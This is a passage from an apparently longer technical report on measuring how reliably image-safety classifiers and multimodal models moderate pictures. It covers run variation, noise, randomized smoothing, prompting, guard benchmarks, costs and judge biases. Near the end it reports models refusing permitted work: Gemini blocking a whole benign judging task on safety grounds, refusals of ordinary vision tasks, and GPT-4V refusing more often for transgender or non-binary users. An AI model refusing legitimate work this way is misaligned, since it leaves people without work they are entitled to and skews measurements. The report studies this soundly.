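The assumption that an edit leaves the correct decision unchanged can also be wrong. Shrinking a meme until its text is unreadable removes part of its content, and a policy may treat a painting differently from a photograph. People still need to check that the content and the correct decision have stayed the same, which is usually easier than labelling the pictures from scratch.

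### The same picture sent twice

A conventional neural network with a fixed threshold normally gives the same answer to the same file. Models that write their answer in words are less predictable. Their temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is, and their answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word.

In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found large variation when they ran eight versions of a screening system based on Google's Gemini on home videos of 43 children at play. At temperature 0, between 16% and 37% of the videos got different labels in repeated runs. Five repeats of the same request gave accuracies up to seven percentage points apart, a difference of three videos.

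A stability test that only looks for changed answers misses errors that repeat in every run. In the same experiment, the model without the researchers' extra steps wrongly flagged nine of the 31 typically developing children in all three runs. Li and colleagues therefore report the share of videos labelled correctly in every run, which requires reference labels. That share was 60.5% for the simple system and 74.4% for their full one.

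Researchers trace the variation to the provider's software, which a customer of a closed service can't change. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which found that language models used as judges can change their votes at temperature 0, gives a partial explanation. A service processes requests in batches that depend on current traffic, and different batches can trigger different calculation routines. The results may then differ by tiny rounding errors, which are enough to change a close decision.

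A higher temperature adds more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how a small text model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to harmful requests, and found that the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. These studies used video and text, so their rates may not apply to a model that gives a one-word verdict on a picture. Testers have to measure the variation for each service.

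The number of runs also affects the result. If a classifier flags a picture with probability q each time, the chance that k independent runs don't all agree is

1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

For q = 0.9, this is 18% with two runs, 27% with three and 41% with five. The same classifier will therefore show a higher flip rate when measured with five runs than with two.

A failure rate can stay stable even when individual decisions change, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that a model judge's average scores barely moved when it scored the same outputs three times. That is reassuring when comparing averages, but it doesn't show that each item got the same score every time.

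### Ordinary processing

Websites often shrink and recompress uploads, and many classifiers resize each picture again before classifying it. These steps can shift the score slightly. If the threshold is 0.7 and processing moves scores by at most 0.02, only pictures with scores between 0.68 and 0.72 can get a different answer. A low rate of changed answers may therefore mean only that the test set contains few borderline pictures. The most informative test uses a sample of the pictures the product actually receives and processes them the way the product does.

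Qu and colleagues roughly approximated such changes by adding random noise to pictures that each classifier had labelled correctly, changing each pixel value by no more than 0.01. The five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench changed at most about 0.1% of their decisions. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, changed 5.5% of its decisions on real photographs and 4.1% on AI-generated pictures, though some of that could be variation between runs. Testing with random noise also reveals little about the worst change of the same size that a deliberate search could find.

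To separate the effect of processing from randomness, the tester can send both the original and the processed version twice. Suppose the classifier flags the original 90% of the time and the processed version 70% of the time. Two runs of the original disagree 18% of the time, two runs of the processed version disagree 42% of the time, and one run of each disagrees 34% of the time. Comparing 34% with 18% would exaggerate the effect of processing, because the processed version is also less consistent with itself. The right comparison is with the average of the two repeat rates, 30%. In general, if q and q′ are the probabilities of a flag before and after processing,

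flip rate between versions − average repeat flip rate = average of (q − q′)²

Here the difference is 4%, or 0.2². The calculation assumes independent runs, so it fails if the service stores its first answer and returns it for an identical file. Sending all the versions of the picture within a short time reduces the risk that a model update causes some of the flips.

How a model is accessed may also affect how consistent its answers are. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with direct API access. On one text safety benchmark without web search, 12.3% of answers were inconsistent through the chat interface and 6.4% through the API. Across all the tests, however, the access method had no statistically significant effect.

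### A change of style or source

Accuracy on photographs doesn't necessarily carry over to AI-generated pictures. UnsafeBench has both, and four of its classifiers got these F1 scores on sexual content:

| Classifier | Training pictures | F1 on real photographs | F1 on AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | None of its own | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| LAION's classifier | Real | 78.3% | 67.8% |
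| NudeNet | Real | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 69.2% | 81.5% |

The pattern fits the earlier explanation for LAION's classifier, that classifiers do best on the kind of picture they were trained on. But the two halves of the benchmark contain different pictures. One half may be harder or have a larger share of unsafe pictures, and either difference would affect F1.

Qu and colleagues noticed many artistic images and many grids of smaller images among the AI-generated pictures that the classifiers got wrong. To test the effect of these features, they took 40 real photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that NudeNet and LAION's classifier or Q16 had correctly flagged. They made six increasingly painterly versions of each photograph and three versions with grids of increasing size. After checking by hand whether the content had stayed the same, they kept only 17 originals and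 their 153 variations.

The three classifiers, all trained only on real pictures, generally became less accurate as the style became stronger and the grids larger. Slight noise had changed almost none of their decisions, so the decline is unlikely to be a reaction to just any alteration. This is reasonable evidence that style and layout contribute to the lower accuracy on AI-generated pictures.

The experiment is too small to measure the size of the effect. The 153 variations are near-duplicates of only 17 pictures, and each level of style or grid size has at most 17 pictures. If a classifier got 12 of 17 right, the Wilson interval would run from 47% to 87%. Each classifier was also meant for only one of the two kinds of content, so the relevant numbers are even smaller. Every original was classified correctly to begin with, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

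A painted photograph also differs from a picture generated from scratch, and most of the AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench come from one generator, Stable Diffusion. A tester who wants to know how a classifier handles a current generator's output needs a separate labelled sample of that output.

### Turning answers into a vote share

Random noise can also recover some of the information lost when the threshold turns a score into a yes or no. The tester adds different random noise to many copies of one picture, submits them all, and calculates the vote share, which is the share of copies that get a particular answer. If the original's score is just above the threshold, the noise will push many copies below it, but if the score is far above, nearly all the copies will still be flagged.

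Suppose the noise moves the hidden score up or down following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.7. The expected share of flagged copies is

Φ((score − 0.7)/0.05)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Scores of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.75 give vote shares of 42%, 58% and 84%, although the last two have the same yes-or-no label. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 both give almost exactly 100%, so the method can't tell them apart.

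When the true share of flagged copies is near 50%, a tester can measure it to within about ten percentage points with 100 copies, three with 1,000, and one with 10,000. If 58 of 100 copies are flagged, the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 67%, so the tester can't be sure which answer is more common. If 232 of 400 are flagged, it runs from 53% to 63%.

The vote share is only a rough substitute for a score, because real noise may spread the scores out and also shift their average, for instance by hiding small details. The vote share measures how consistently the classifier gives the same answer under this kind of noise, so a share of 84% doesn't mean that the picture has an 84% chance of being unsafe.

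### From votes to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns the vote share into a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define a new classifier that gives the original classifier's most common answer across noisy copies of the picture. They proved that the new classifier's answer can't change as long as the altered picture stays within a certain distance of the original, called the radius.

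The noise is normally distributed and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no classifier, the tester would:

1. submit about 100 noisy copies and note the more common answer;
2. submit a larger number of new noisy copies and count how many get that answer;
3. calculate a lower confidence limit, p, for its vote share, using the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method;
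4. if p is above 0.5, calculate the radius, and otherwise report no result.

The formula is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the function from the vote-share example. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. The separate batch in step 2 matters because using the same copies to choose the winner and to measure its share would tend to overstate the share.

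The proof looks for the worst classifier that would still produce the observed votes. It turns out to be one that divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction in which the picture moves. If the picture moves by a distance d, the vote share under this worst classifier falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the share can fall as low as 91% at a distance of 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.58, where the majority is no longer certain. These are the worst cases for any classifier with the same votes. The proof doesn't use scores, gradients or assumptions about the model's design, so it holds even when the classifier returns only a label.

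A radius of 0.58 is small. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Within this radius, one value could change by 148 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by two steps moves it 3.0, five times the radius. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover many ordinary cases of recompression, let alone a change of style.

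### The guarantee covers the voting classifier

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the deployed one that supplies the votes. A website that checks each upload once gets no protection from the guarantee. The deployed classifier could flag 99% of the noisy copies and still pass the original, or pass another picture well within the radius. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction about its own extension of the method, and *Position* (2025) also assigns the certificate to the smoothed classifier.

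An operator could deploy the voting classifier, but every upload would then need many queries. The guarantee would still only mean that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a wrong answer could have a large radius.

Ordinary classifiers also tend to do badly on noisy pictures. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps, which can hide much of a picture's detail. Salman and colleagues added a denoiser, a model that removes noise from the picture before it reaches the classifier. They measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the voting classifier gets right with at least a given radius. For an ordinary classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 31%. The method needed no access to the classifier's internals.

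They also tried the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The denoisers improved the results on all four, which shows that smoothing can work through queries alone. However, the services were labelling everyday objects, not classifying pictures as safe or unsafe.

Better denoisers have since improved the results. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing image-generation model as a denoiser for an existing classifier. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. In all these cases, the guarantee covers the whole combination of denoiser, classifier and vote.

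### What the guarantee costs in queries

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, n unanimous copies give a lower limit of p = 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, this gives the largest radius that a tester can guarantee:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 688 | 0.990 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
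| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

If ten of 1,000 copies got the other answer, the radius would fall from 0.62 to about 0.49.

Reaching a radius of 0.58 takes at least 788 queries per picture, including the first 100, or about 315,000 queries for 400 unsafe pictures. Measuring the false negative rate on the same pictures takes 400 queries. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 pictures this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Salman and colleagues had to limit their test of commercial services to 100 pictures with 100 noisy copies each because of their budget.

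A tester who can accept a smaller radius can skip most of the queries. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, using another model to label each response as harmful or harmless. On average, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did, which is close to the ratio in the table. They also proved that the radius remains valid when the labelling model makes mistakes, provided that model is wrong less than half the time and equally often on harmful and harmless responses.

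*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) presents a method that saves queries by setting the number of copies for each picture during the test. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the work per picture nearly tenfold, but their method uses the model's probabilities, so it may not suit a tester who sees only labels.

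The largest recent reduction in model calls comes with a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the votes with a check that they calibrate on a separate set of pictures. On ImageNet, this cut the model calls per picture from 2,000 to 51, with 50 to determine the majority answer and one for the check. The method certified 56% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for standard smoothing. Its guarantee holds only on average. The expected share of pictures that pass the check even though a small change has flipped their answer is at most 5%. The guarantee does not cover any particular picture or category, so the failures could all fall on one kind of unsafe content.

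## How well do proprietary multimodal models classify unsafe pictures?

Proprietary multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini recognise more kinds of unsafe picture than most conventional classifiers, but their accuracy depends heavily on their instructions. In UnsafeBench, rewording the prompt raised GPT-4V's F1 from 0.61 to 0.71. Two research groups that tested the open model GuardReasoner-VL on the same benchmark in 2026 reported F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.84. A test therefore measures a particular combination of model, policy text, question and method of reading the answer, and its result may not hold if any of these changes.

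### From free text to a yes or no

A general-purpose model takes a picture and a written prompt and returns text. Qu and colleagues wrote three prompts. The first told the model to classify the picture as safe or unsafe, without defining "unsafe". The second added a definition of the category under test; for hate, this included hateful symbols and negative stereotypes. The third also told the model to forget its own definition. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third.

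The last two prompts named the kind of content to look for, a hint that a deployed filter doesn't get. A filter has to fit all 11 definitions into one prompt or ask 11 questions about every picture. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used separate questions to test models on videos that advertisers might want to avoid. It asked, for example, whether a video featured alcohol, and flagged the video if any answer in a category was yes.

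With separate questions, wrong flags accumulate. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to each of k questions on a share f of safe pictures, and the errors are independent, then

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 11 questions and an error rate of 2% on each, the classifier flags 20% of safe pictures.

Testers then turn each reply into a label. Levi and colleagues required a strict "YES" or "NO". Qu and colleagues let the models answer freely and trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), which tests text models, uses a cruder rule that counts any reply containing the word "unsafe" as a flag, even "I see nothing unsafe here". Testers can catch such mistakes by reading a random sample of replies.

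Some replies give no clear verdict. Qu and colleagues gave these a random verdict, while *SingGuard* (2026), a study from Ant Group, counted unreadable replies as wrong. Only about 0.1% of replies in UnsafeBench were uncertain, so the choice hardly mattered there. But suppose 5% of the replies on unsafe pictures are unclear and the model misses 10% of the rest. The false negative rate is then 9.5% if unclear replies count as flags, 12.0% if the tester assigns them at random, and 14.5% if they count as misses. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as flags.

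The last choice is whether to combine several answers. Qu and colleagues used the majority verdict from the three prompts. If each prompt gave a wrong answer with probability e, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

Taking a majority vote across three prompts gave GPT-4V an F1 of 0.709, no better than the third prompt alone. If the prompts' errors were independent, voting would reduce an error rate of 20% to about 10%, but the errors of one model are not independent. Voting still protects a tester who doesn't know in advance which prompt will work best, but it triples the number of queries.

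### Two different jobs

A multimodal model used as a filter decides which pictures users may see, so it has to be fast, and each mistake affects one picture. A model used as a judge supplies the reference labels for testing another classifier. It can take much longer, but its mistakes distort every error rate the tester calculates.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used a moderation service to compare how often different image generators produce unsafe pictures. Repeating the analysis with a second classifier gave the same overall pattern, with multimodal language models producing more unsafe pictures than diffusion models. This supports the comparison but doesn't confirm the rates, since both classifiers could be too strict or too lenient.

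### The 2024 baseline

GPT-4V scored an overall F1 of 0.709 on UnsafeBench, well above the two open vision-language models, InstructBLIP (0.559) and LLaVA (0.549). None of the conventional classifiers covered all 11 categories, but researchers often combine two small, fast ones, Q16 and NudeNet, and flag a picture if either one does. That pair was not far behind GPT-4V, with an F1 of 0.665 on the categories it covered.

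GPT-4V's F1 score varied widely between categories. It was 0.847 on sexual content and 0.839 on shocking content, but 0.492 on health and 0.423 on hate. Its overall scores on real photographs (0.712) and AI-generated pictures (0.707) were almost equal, but on hate it scored 0.556 for photographs and 0.254 for AI-generated pictures. On political content, it scored higher for AI-generated pictures (0.909) than for photographs (0.605). Some of these differences may come from the share of unsafe pictures in each group, which affects F1.

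Hate was also the category where Q16 clearly beat GPT-4V on F1, but the two error rates show that the models failed in different ways:

| Hateful pictures | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 30.6% | 14.4% |
| False positive rate | 16.6% | 42.5% |
| F1 | 0.533 | 0.423 |

GPT-4V missed fewer than half as many hateful pictures as Q16, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many safe ones. Putting these rates into the F1 formula shows that only about 16% of the pictures in this comparison were unsafe, so wrong flags lowered the score considerably. If more than about 49% had been unsafe, GPT-4V would have had a higher F1 than Q16 with the same error rates.

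In a batch of 1,000 pictures with 160 hateful ones, GPT-4V would catch about 26 more hateful pictures than Q16 and wrongly flag about 218 more safe ones. GPT-4V is the better choice for such a batch only if missing a hateful picture does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly flagging a safe one. Both models missed some well-known hateful symbols, such as a tattooed swastika.

### Breaking the policy into small questions

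Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, tried to get better decisions from existing models without training them on labelled pictures. Their method, CLUE, has five steps:

1. **Make the rules objective.** A language model rates each rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity and rewrites those that score below 9. One rule banned pictures of people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" and scored 6. The new version specifies an angle of more than 90 degrees and scored 9.
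2. **Drop irrelevant rules.** CLIP compares the picture with the text of each rule. In their test, this removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that the pictures actually broke.
3. **Split each rule into preconditions.** A ban on showing fatal injuries becomes three checks: a person or animal is visible, the body has bloody injuries, and the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all three.
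4. **Check each precondition and correct for the model's prior leanings.** The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the method compares the probabilities of those two words with and without the picture.
5. **Reason only when unsure.** If the probabilities don't settle the matter, the model explains its reasoning in writing before it answers.

Step 3 helps because even strong models can make mistakes when applying a long rule. The supplement to *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* describes a case in which GPT-4o answered wrongly in all ten attempts when asked about a full rule, but correctly when asked only about the precondition.

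Step 4 corrects for the fact that a model may favour one answer before it sees the picture. The method calculates s, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is ShieldGemma 2's score without its two adjustable settings. It then asks the same question without the picture to get a baseline, s₀. The picture fails the precondition if s − s₀ is below −0.3s₀, and meets it if s − s₀ is above 0.8(1 − s₀). With a baseline of 0.2, a score below 0.14 means no and a score above 0.84 means yes; with a baseline of 0.6, the limits are 0.42 and 0.92.

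Surroundings can mislead a model too. In one example, blood on the ground and on an animal's legs led an open model to report that the animal's throat was slit. For scores between the two limits, the method therefore removes the main object from the picture and queries the model again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the evidence was in the object itself, and the picture meets the precondition. If the result is still unclear, the method moves to step 5. Only 3.2% of preconditions reached that step in the test with InternVL2-8B, an open model.

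### What the method achieved

Wang and colleagues generated about 700 pictures that broke one of 14 rules on sexual content and gore, and about 700 that came close without breaking any. If there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe pictures, the published recall and accuracy imply the error rates below. The baseline is a single query that contains all the rules and asks for a direct yes or no.

| Model | Misses, single query | Misses, CLUE | Wrong flags, single query | Wrong flags, CLUE |
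|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | 20.3% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 20.0% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 21.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.7% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 16.3% |

For the two larger models, CLUE reduced both kinds of error. InternVL2-76B reached 94.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.949, compared with 85.5% and 0.846 for the single query. The two smaller models missed far fewer unsafe pictures but wrongly flagged many more safe ones. Their accuracy still rose by a large margin on a balanced test, but on a website where unsafe pictures are rare, the additional false flags could outweigh the benefit of catching more unsafe pictures.

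Some of the improvement comes from making the policy easier to apply. Accuracy on the rule about poses rose from 74% to 98% after the rewrite, but the new rule allows a suggestive pose at 80 degrees. Many policies on hate or deception would be harder to express as measurable conditions. The benchmark contains no such rules and no real photographs.

A tester who sees only labels can still use much of the method. Rewriting rules, splitting them into preconditions and asking for written reasoning require only text replies, and CLIP can run on the tester's own computer. The correction in step 4 and the confidence test that decides when to use step 5 both require the model's word probabilities. Leaving out the corrected probability check cut InternVL2-8B's accuracy from 87.4% to 66.6%, so testers without these probabilities shouldn't expect the published results. They could ask each question many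 times at a temperature above zero and use the share of "Yes" answers as a rough substitute, but this would add many queries to a method that already asks several questions per picture.

### The record in 2026

Recent comparisons include both proprietary models and open guard models, which are downloadable models trained specifically to classify unsafe content. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes two of the best-known guard models: Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta made by pruning a larger one, and GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained on 123,000 examples with written reasoning.

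*SingGuard* reports F1 scores on UnsafeBench of 0.543 for GPT-5.1 and 0.496 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both are well below GPT-4V's 0.709 from 2024, but differences in testing mean the gap doesn't show that newer models are worse. Qu and colleagues combined three prompts, two of which defined the relevant category, while the *SingGuard* team ran all models through a common interface of its own and used only part of the benchmark. Both models did much better on *SingGuard*'s other image tests. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.878 on hateful memes and 0.868 on weapons.

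The open guard models give a clearer view of how much the set-up matters. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested several of the same guards on UnsafeBench:

| F1 on UnsafeBench | Song and colleagues | *SingGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Both tests used roughly 2,000 pictures, so chance can't explain gaps as large as those for GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. The gaps could come from differences in the policy text, the required answer format or the treatment of unreadable replies. GuardReasoner-VL ranks first among these four in one test and third in the other.

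Such differences can arise on UnsafeBench because it has no standard policy prompt. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added OpenAI's content policy and reported results for nine of the 11 categories. The paper's own guard scored 0.722 overall but 0.506 on hate, its weakest category.

Most of these comparisons come from teams presenting their own guard. Those teams know how to prompt their own model, and some have trained it on similar material. *SingGuard*, for example, used UnsafeBench's training pictures and kept the test pictures separate. This avoids the simplest form of contamination, but its guard could still have learned how UnsafeBench's annotators judge pictures.

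Recent tests also show large differences between proprietary models. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) compared eight leading models on food safety, construction safety, platform content and advertising. Gemini models had the best recall in all four areas. Most of the others did reasonably well on construction safety but missed many more violations in platform content. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 synthetic unsafe pictures. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the sexual content.

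A model with high recall can also wrongly flag many safe videos. Levi and colleagues tested two models on videos, and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 2% of the risky ones while GPT-4o missed about 17%. The published precision figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the safe videos and GPT-4o about 6%. Their F1 scores, 0.91 and 0.87, barely reflect this difference.

### Following a policy that changes

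The main attraction of a prompted model is that an operator can change the policy without training a new classifier. Song and colleagues tested whether the decisions change with the policy. They built 2,000 test cases from 265 pictures, pairing each picture with an average of about eight policies. One policy might allow nudity in medical education, while another bans it everywhere.

Their Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same picture but different correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. Tossing a coin for each case would score 25% on average, while a model that ignores the policy and always gives the same answer for a picture would score zero.

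| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% | 3.30 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 |
| People | 89.0% | 90.1% | not reported | not reported |

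GuardReasoner-VL had the same F1 as GPT-5.4, but its accuracy was barely better than guessing. On a test where half the pictures are unsafe, a classifier that flags every picture gets an F1 of 67%, so an F1 of 58% is no evidence that a classifier can tell safe pictures from unsafe ones. The Policy Shift Score shows that the older guards mostly gave the same answer regardless of the policy.

PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, was trained on the kinds of policy used in half of the test. On the half with new policies, Gemini was more accurate (78.3% compared with 69.9%), although PolicyShiftGuard still had the better Policy Shift Score. The reference labels also came partly from three vision-language models, which recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon. Fixed rules then turned the majority answer into a label. People disagreed with about 11% of these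 labels, so the test can't reliably distinguish between very good classifiers.

Piao and colleagues found that a guard trained on a single policy can fail under others. They used 62 pairs of pictures, each an unsafe original and a safe edited version, and had people label them under five policies, which ranged from allowing everything to banning even a kiss. After conventional training on the most permissive policy, a model classified every picture as safe. It scored 100% under that policy and 0% under the other four.

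*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models. It also checks whether their decisions change when they should, by presenting the same picture and text with different additional context. One of its measures counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version right. The developers of these proprietary models have since released newer ones, so the published scores don't measure their latest products.

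### Time and money

In 2024, classifying 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, according to Qu and colleagues. The most detailed recent cost comparison is for video. Levi and colleagues had models and professional reviewers assess up to the first minute of 1,500 videos:

| Classifier, cheapest first | Total cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 0.91 |
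| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, run on their own machine | $459 | 0.86 |
| Professional reviewers | $974 | 0.98 |

The reviewers cost about 65 cents per video and Flash-Lite less than two cents. The small models were as accurate as the more expensive large ones. Using an open model did not save money, because Levi and colleagues had to pay for the computer it ran on. These are 2025 prices for models that are no longer current. The reviewers' F1 comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their work, which may give a higher score than a comparison with a fresh set of labels.

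Speed matters most for a filter. PolicyShiftGuard answers in about five tokens and takes about a sixth of a second per picture, while the proprietary models in the same test take a second or more. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another small open guard, with 4 billion parameters, that accepts custom policies and takes about a third less time than Llama Guard 4 on pictures with text. CLUE takes 22 to 102 seconds per picture, depending on the model, which is too slow for most upload filters. As a judge, it could label a test set of 1,400 pictures in about 40 hours with the largest model.

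The number of queries can affect the total cost more than the price of each one. Sending GPT-4V the 38,000 unsafe pictures needed to measure a 1% miss rate to within a tenth of its value would cost about $760 at the 2024 price. Certifying a single picture with the 788 queries from the smoothing example would cost about $16.

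## What biases does a proprietary judge bring into the measurement?

A proprietary judge can raise or lower the measured failure rate. It may refuse to label some pictures, make the same mistakes as the classifier, apply its own standards instead of the tester's policy, favour its maker's products, or change between tests. Testing more pictures doesn't reduce these biases, but a tester can check for each one. Most of the evidence comes from models that judge text, so it shows that a bias is possible but not how large it would be for pictures.

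### Refusals are missing answers

A judge's refusals aren't spread evenly across the test set. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked models which emotion people would feel when looking at each of 1,676 pictures from three psychology collections. GPT-4.1 blocked 34 of the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88, including 58 of the 692 in one collection. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered for all 692. Its F1 was 68.5% on the full collection and 71.8% on the 634 pictures that the older model had accepted, so the blocked pictures were harder than average. Nowicki and colleagues think they were probably more intense too.

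In a safety test, the pictures the judge refuses to label probably include many of the most blatantly unsafe ones. Leaving them out makes unsafe pictures look rarer than they are. If the classifier catches most of them, leaving them out also makes its false negative rate look higher than it is.

A refusal doesn't prove that an image is unsafe. In *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025), Gemini's safety settings left 2% of the tasks unanswered, although the test used only standard computer vision images. Customers with ordinary accounts could not change the settings for images.

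Suppose a judge receives 1,000 pictures, refuses to judge 60 and calls 90 of the rest unsafe. The unsafe share of the set is then between 9%, if all 60 refused pictures are safe, and 15%, if they are all unsafe. The judge's other answers can't narrow this range. Allowing for chance, by taking the lower Wilson limit for 90 pictures and the upper one for 150, widens it to between 7.4% and 17.3%.

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues counted a model's refusals as "unsafe" because the picture had triggered the model's safeguards. The refusing model was the classifier under test, so this choice matches a product that blocks any picture its model refuses to assess. When the refusing model is the judge, the same choice always gives the highest estimate of the share of unsafe pictures that any way of counting refusals could give.

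The effect on the false negative rate depends on how the classifier labeled the refused pictures. Suppose it missed 18 of the 90 pictures that the judge labeled unsafe, flagged 50 of the 60 refused pictures, and passed the other ten.

| Assumption about the 60 refused pictures | Share of unsafe pictures | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All are safe | 9.0% | 18/90 = 20.0% |
| Left out | 9.6% | 18/90 = 20.0% |
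| All are unsafe | 15.0% | 28/150 = 18.7% |
| Only the 50 flagged ones are unsafe | 14.0% | 18/140 = 12.9% |
| Only the ten passed ones are unsafe | 10.0% | 28/100 = 28.0% |

The three simplest treatments give almost the same false negative rate, which could easily reassure a tester, but the true rate may be anywhere from 12.9% to 28.0%. If the judge calls u pictures unsafe and the classifier missed m of them, and if the classifier flagged a of the refused pictures and passed b, the bounds are

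m/(u + a) and (m + b)/(u + b)

*JMed48k* (2026), a medical benchmark for vision-language models, reports results in three ways, with refusals counted as wrong, left out, or replaced by the model's accuracy when forced to guess. A tester with only 60 refused pictures can do better by having people label them.

Sometimes a judge's instructions cause its refusals. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT replied to 100 sensitive statements through their websites and APIs. They planned to have Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which replies were more restricted, but it blocked every request, citing safety reasons. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task. The material was text, but the same could happen with pictures. If a judge refuses everything, the bounds on the failure rate run from 0% to 100%. Sending the instructions with an obviously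 harmless picture shows whether the wording alone triggers the refusal.

Refusals can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4V classify the gender of people in pictures, changing only the stated gender of the user. GPT-4V refused significantly more often when the user was described as transgender or non-binary than as male or female. A judge's instructions should therefore leave out any description of the tester, unless the aim is to measure its effect.

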